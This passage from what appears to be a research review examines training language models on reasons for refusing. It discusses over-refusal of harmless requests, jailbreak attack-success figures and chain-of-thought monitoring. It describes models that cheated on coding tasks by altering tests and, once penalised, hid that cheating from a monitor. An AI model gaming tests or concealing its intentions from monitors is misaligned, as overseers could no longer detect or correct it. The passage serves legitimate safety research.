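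The friendly opening was nearly as harmful as the refusal, which suggests that much of the problem is repetition. If every reply to a harmful request starts with the same words, a model can learn to produce those words whenever a request contains a risky term. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal sentence only to the training replies, about 51 of them, whose requests contained a particular keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%, while the other versions of the model stayed at 88% or higher. The result for "money" is less clear, because the share answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the keyword but also fell to 42% in all the versions that targeted a different word.

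They also checked whether the benefit came from longer replies. Reasons cut to a single sentence still worked much better than refusal sentences of about the same length.

Another comparison comes close to a control with meaningless reasons. Kim and Kim rewrote the reasons to either name the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") or refer to it vaguely ("this kind of behavior is illegal"). With the vague reasons, Llama answered 66% of the XSTest requests and 60% of the OKTest ones, almost the same as with the original reasons. With the specific reasons, it answered 80% and 72%. So naming the action helps, but most of the improvement over stock refusals occurs without it. Even the vague reasons mention illegality and harm, so they aren't meaningless. Attaching the reason for refusing one request to a different request would be a stricter test.

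### Changes inside the model

Reasoning-based training might change how a model decides to refuse, or only what it writes before refusing. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) motivates such training with an experiment that switched off the neurons that mattered most for a model's reasoning. The model became much worse at reasoning tasks but hardly changed on safety tasks, and the paper concludes that refusals are shallow. But the safety tasks were considerably easier, so a damaged model might have managed them even if it normally used some reasoning.

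In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three small models in different ways and compared their activations. Ordinary fine-tuning used requests and replies. Reasoning-based fine-tuning added an explanation before each safety decision. A third method, ORPO, trained the model to prefer a good reply to a bad one.

For each layer, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. This difference is a direction that separates the two kinds of request. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based fine-tuning. After reasoning-based fine-tuning, the separation in Llama and Qwen also grew gradually through the network instead of peaking in the middle layers.

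The models' behavior changed too. In the results below, attack success is the share of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test, many of them disguised, that the model complied with.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, with reasoning | Harmless requests refused, ordinary | Harmless requests refused, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% | 6.7% | 59.6% | 42.8% |
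| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 36.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.4% | 4.3% | 62.4% | 24.0% |

Reasoning helped much less on a second collection of disguised requests, and Qwen did slightly worse with it than without it. ORPO generally blocked more attacks than reasoning did, but it made Gemma refuse far more harmless requests.

Nguyen and colleagues take the internal differences as a sign that reasoning-based training installs a distinct kind of refusal. The consistency across three models is good evidence that something changed, but it is less clear what. If a model has learned to write an explanation first, its refusal doesn't need to be settled by the time it finishes reading the request, and that alone might make its activations look different. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers say they couldn't control the explanations' length and style. A model trained on equally long but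 irrelevant explanations might show the same pattern.

### Training on irrelevant reasoning

Several of these experiments rule out some alternative explanations. Li and colleagues changed the content of the reasons, Baines and colleagues used unrelated documents, and Kim and Kim made the reasons shorter and vaguer. But none of these comparisons keeps the safe behavior and replaces the reason for it with an irrelevant one, which would be the equivalent of the random image regions that raised accuracy as much as the human annotations did.

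Outside safety research, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving the path, each model had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores a map square by square. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step. For some models, the training data paired each maze and its correct path with the search steps from a different maze.

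The models trained on swapped steps found correct paths about as often as those trained on the right ones, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Even the models trained on the right steps sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate but didn't consistently make the steps more valid.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar experiment on question answering, in which fine-tuning on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of safety training in which simple reasoning improved safety about as much as more elaborate reasoning. This result weakens the case for long explanations, but simple reasons can still be relevant.

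The maze results may not carry over to ethics. Valmeekam and colleagues' models had never learned any language, so the words for the search steps meant nothing to them before training. A large language model already associates "this would hurt someone" with many other situations, so a good explanation could help it apply an example to those situations. The cheese experiment suggests that it does. But the maze results show that a model can benefit from writing steps that have nothing to do with the problem, so better performance after training on reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning caused it.

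The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on Kutasov and colleagues' data. Researchers could keep every recommendation but swap the explanations between dilemmas. They could also replace the explanations with bad reasons for good conduct, such as declining to blackmail someone because the plan might fail. If misconduct still fell to about 1%, the ethical content of the explanations would be very unlikely to have caused the drop. The test with bad reasons would be more informative, because swapped explanations would still expose the model to a good deal of sensible ethics.

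### Penalizing bad intentions

Developers who can read a model's chain of thought can also penalize what it contains. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The intention to cheat was often explicit in their chains of thought. During the training of one advanced OpenAI model, a monitor that read the model's chain of thought and actions caught 95% of cases of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

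In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks where cheating was easy and a program could detect the cheating. With ordinary rewards, the model cheated more and more, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought eventually caught almost every case. They then trained another copy that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the chain of thought.

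This copy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first, and the penalty clearly helped early in training. But the copy later cheated at a substantial rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. The model would discuss reasonable ways to fix the program in its chain of thought, then alter a test instead.

The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating. Explanation regularization has the same weakness, but the consequences are worse here because the penalty also ruined the developer's best way to detect cheating. Without the separate program that detected it, the researchers would have seen good results and reasoning that didn't mention cheating.

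The experiment made it fairly easy for the model to hide its cheating, because the monitor didn't see the model's actions and the cheating took little planning. Baker and colleagues think more complex cheating may be harder to hide, though this may become less true as models improve.

OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought until someone finds a way to apply it without teaching models to hide their intentions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to private thinking, which a model can do without being punished. The same concern explains why the grader in the last step of deliberative alignment sees only the reply.

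The advice has proved difficult to follow. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chains of thought of some recent models during reinforcement learning, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, at least the second such incident at the company. The post says this is harmful because it makes the model's written reasoning a less reliable sign of its intentions. It adds that Anthropic's risk report for the model did not rely much on that reasoning.

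Supplying good reasons may carry some of the same risk. Baker and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on model chains of thought, as deliberative alignment does, might also make its reasoning less revealing, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen this effect. A model trained on thousands of conscientious chains of thought learns to imitate how they are written. Li and colleagues' method offers a way around this. Training on their documents and then on examples without chains of thought reduced misconduct more than training on examples with chains of thought. The model learns the reasons from the documents, so developers don't have to train its chain of thought.
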